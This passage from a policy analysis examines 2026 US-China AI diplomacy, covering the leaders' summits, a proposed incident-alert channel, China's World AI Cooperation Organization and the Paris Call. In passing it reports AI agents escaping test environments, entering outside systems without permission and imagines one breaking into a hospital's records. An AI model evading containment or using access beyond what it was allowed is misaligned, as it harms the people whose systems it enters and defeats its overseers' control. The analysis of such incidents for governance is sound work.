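It is a political statement with no means of verification, and it does not rule out AI influence on the decision. An AI system could still analyse radar data, report incoming missiles and recommend a response. An officer with six minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation, though a person would formally have made the decision. Beijing probably gave up little, since there is no sign that China had planned to hand such decisions to a machine. The statement also does not apply to commercial laboratories.

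### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. They discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, as *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) noted before their next meeting. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety, but that few details had emerged by July.

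Some American supporters of the talks gave reasons that are unlikely to have reassured Beijing. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience in July that dialogue would let Washington see China's successes and failures in AI. Without it, she said, the United States would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Any Chinese official who read her remarks had a reason to send negotiators who would disclose little.

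On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to a Chinese trade delegation in Manhattan. The proposal left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately respond, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The ministry's count is defensible because the meeting was the first under the trade mechanism, but it leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. The ministry also promised to stay in contact on follow-up work through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close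 communication* (2026).

The change of negotiators could help or harm the talks. He Lifeng is one of China's most senior economic officials and used to run the NDRC, which now coordinates AI policy, so he can get an answer from the leadership more easily than a department head could. But he and Bessent are also negotiating over tariffs, soya beans and rare earths, so either side could hold up progress on AI safety to win concessions on those issues.

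Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi spoke more warmly of cooperation that day, telling Trump that the two AI powers should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026). In general terms, he also called for the two countries to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, prevent its misuse together and keep it under human control.

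### Two accounts of one agreement

The leaders finished the visit without a formal agreement on AI, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on the visit's last day. The two governments instead published parallel statements. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese statement followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. The last row of the table adds the agenda that Bessent described in November.

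| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Expected agenda | Tests before release; human authority over important decisions | No specific subjects published |

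"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the name, but Chinese official texts have kept the ordinary term. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so anyone who reads only the American text might think the governments had agreed on a much narrower and more alarming subject than they had.

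Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the November meeting as the "next round", which implies that Beijing counted the New York talks as the first. The two accounts agree on the substance. In both, the two countries promise an exchange of views and a channel of communication, and neither account mentions weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or duties for companies.

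The visit produced no major breakthrough in other areas either. The governments extended their trade truce by two months and planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought that focusing on working-level contacts and crisis management might make the relationship more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy could.

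### What an incident channel needs

If an AI agent being tested in California escaped and broke into a Chengdu hospital's records, the hospital's security staff would see stolen passwords and traffic from American servers. Chinese officials could easily conclude that an American intelligence agency was responsible, and might order a counterattack. A message from Washington within the hour, explaining that a test had gone wrong and listing the servers involved, could prevent that and help the hospital cut off the agent.

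Before anyone could send the message, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident. The World Internet Conference group's definition, which requires actual harm, would include the break-in at the hospital but exclude Kimi K3's evasion of its test environment in August. The difference in names also matters. If American officials took "SI incidents" to mean failures of the most advanced systems, while Chinese officials took "AI incidents" to include a wave of deepfakes about the Party, each side would be puzzled when the other sent a message or did not send one.

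The two governments would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Developers see minor misbehaviour in their models constantly, and officials who received forty alerts a week would stop reading them. If the threshold were very high, a warning might come only after the other side had noticed the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier problem when they agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, because both knew what counted as a launch. The nearest equivalent for AI might be an agent that has entered a computer system in the other country without permission, or one that its developer has tried and failed to stop.

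A direct line for AI would also need someone to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined, although the two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link for years. The official on duty for an AI line would need technical knowledge, permission to reply without waiting for a vice premier, and the ability to contact a laboratory at night. In China, the CAC, the national computer emergency centre and the Ministry of State Security could each claim the job.

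Secrecy may be the hardest problem. The most useful alert would tell the hospital which software flaw the agent had used, but it would also give a rival government a working method of attack. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and the Ministry of State Security takes part in testing related to such flaws, so American officials would worry about where the information went. Chinese officials would have the same worry about American agencies. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

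The two governments have said very little publicly about how the channel would work. Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not disclosed who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. The governments may have settled some of these points privately, and there would be good reasons to keep duty officers' names confidential. But the channel could work only if developers knew what counts as an incident.

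That is because a government can only pass on what it knows. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. With a similar delay, even a fully staffed line between Washington and Beijing would carry a warning three months late.

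China has the same gap. TC260's emergency guidelines do not cover loss of control, and the reporting duty that the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng hinted at is not yet law. In July 2026 TC260 invited organisations to help write a guidance document on emergency management for AI applications, according to the industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The committee could use the document to tell Chinese companies when to report an escaped agent, which would help the channel more than another leaders' meeting.

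### The round due in November

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date for a separate session. No public record of one had appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the promised round took place.

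Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The published accounts of that conversation differ more than those of September. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It attributes the words to Xi alone and reports no new agreement on AI.

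Trump told NBC that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was some movement from September, when he had wanted no change, but on the day of his NBC remarks he also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

Bessent gave the most specific account. In an interview on 20 November, he said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no AI system should launch a major military operation by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. However, both governments published the 2024 commitment, while this one rests on Bessent's description.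 China's deputy ambassador to the UN had urged caution on military AI in September, so Beijing may well agree with the principle, but it is less likely to feel bound by a commitment it has not published.

The governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the November exchange. If so, they kept to the date, but there is no sign that they compared methods of testing models or finished setting up the channel. Officials could also have met without announcing it. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an online event on 23 November, treated the dialogue and the channel as still in progress. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

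### The World AI Cooperation Organization

During these talks, China was also setting up its own global organisation for AI cooperation. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke at the next conference, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement on China's behalf.

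*网信产业动态周报* summarises the agreement, under which the organisation is to be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote international cooperation on AI and its global governance, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. The digest names no signatory apart from China. Membership matters because a body that included the main AI powers could negotiate common rules for frontier models, while one made up mostly of countries that use Chinese models would deal more with access and training.

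The United States is unlikely to join a Chinese-led AI organisation. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Without American membership, the organisation would have no influence over the laboratories that built Mythos and the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Frontier risk appears to be a small part of the organisation's work. "Safe" is one of three adjectives in the summary of its aims, and the Chinese word is again the broad *anquan*. The summary doesn't mention misuse, loss of control, or any power to inspect laboratories or test models. The next day, the NDRC and other ministries published a plan for international cooperation that gives safety a similarly small place. One of its eight programmes is for joint work on safety governance. The others cover data, computing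 power, open-source sharing, applications, training, standards and the ethical use of AI.

The organisation could still help limit misuse. If researchers found that a popular open-weight model gave real help with biological weapons, it could warn hospitals and laboratories in its African and South-East Asian member countries and help their governments screen orders for genetic material. It might not do so if the model were Chinese, because its host government sees the spread of Chinese open models as a national achievement.

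### The Paris Call

Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on the 9th. The technology site The Next Web reported that signatories promised to arrange outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

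Beijing is not known to have given a reason. A week later a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about a separate declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles", according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Her reply was about that declaration, not the Paris Call, though officials might well have said something similar about the Call.

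China may have found the clause on outside testing harder to accept than the promise of shared alerts, which cannot have been much of an obstacle because Beijing had just accepted a similar arrangement with Washington. Chinese officials may also have seen little to gain from joining a small group that others had organised. China does not refuse French texts on principle, since it had signed the Paris summit declaration in February 2025 along with some 60 other governments.

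### Danger findings, trade or status

The events of 2026 cannot explain two of the steps, which came earlier. Biden and Xi made the nuclear statement 17 months before Mythos, and Li proposed the Shanghai organisation nine months before it. The Fudan University results were available when Li spoke, but his proposal was mainly about cooperation and access. China's interest in status explains the organisation much better, because the organisation gives China a headquarters and a leading role while the United States is withdrawing from such bodies.

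The incident channel is the step most likely to have been a response to findings about AI's dangers. Chow reports that Mythos raised high-level concern in both capitals before the talks resumed. By 14 September, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The channel also fits the events of July, when agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. If the two governments had only wanted a friendly announcement, they could have chosen AI in medicine. But the United States proposed the channel and Beijing accepted within a week, which suggests that the proposal required little that China was reluctant to give.

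Trade negotiations explain the setting of the agreement and perhaps its speed. The same officials were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and both leaders wanted results to announce. A channel without a published threshold required little of either side. Only days earlier, Beijing had rejected a more demanding request to slow AI development.

Trade is probably not the whole explanation, though. If it were, China would probably have demanded something on chips in return. It had used the Geneva meeting to protest against American chip restrictions, but in 2026 it accepted talks that excluded them. Washington tightened the restrictions again on 16 November, and three days later Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. This is the best evidence that Chinese leaders see some value in the talks themselves.

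This evidence is not conclusive, because Xi had other reasons to stay calm. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes a détente already strained by the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal. A walkout over AI would have put both the deal and the Miami meeting at risk. The findings about AI's dangers probably helped put AI incidents on the agenda, while the trade negotiations made it easy for China to agree. Unlike in Geneva, trade negotiators run the dialogue, so it could stall if the truce, which now expires in January 2027, breaks down.
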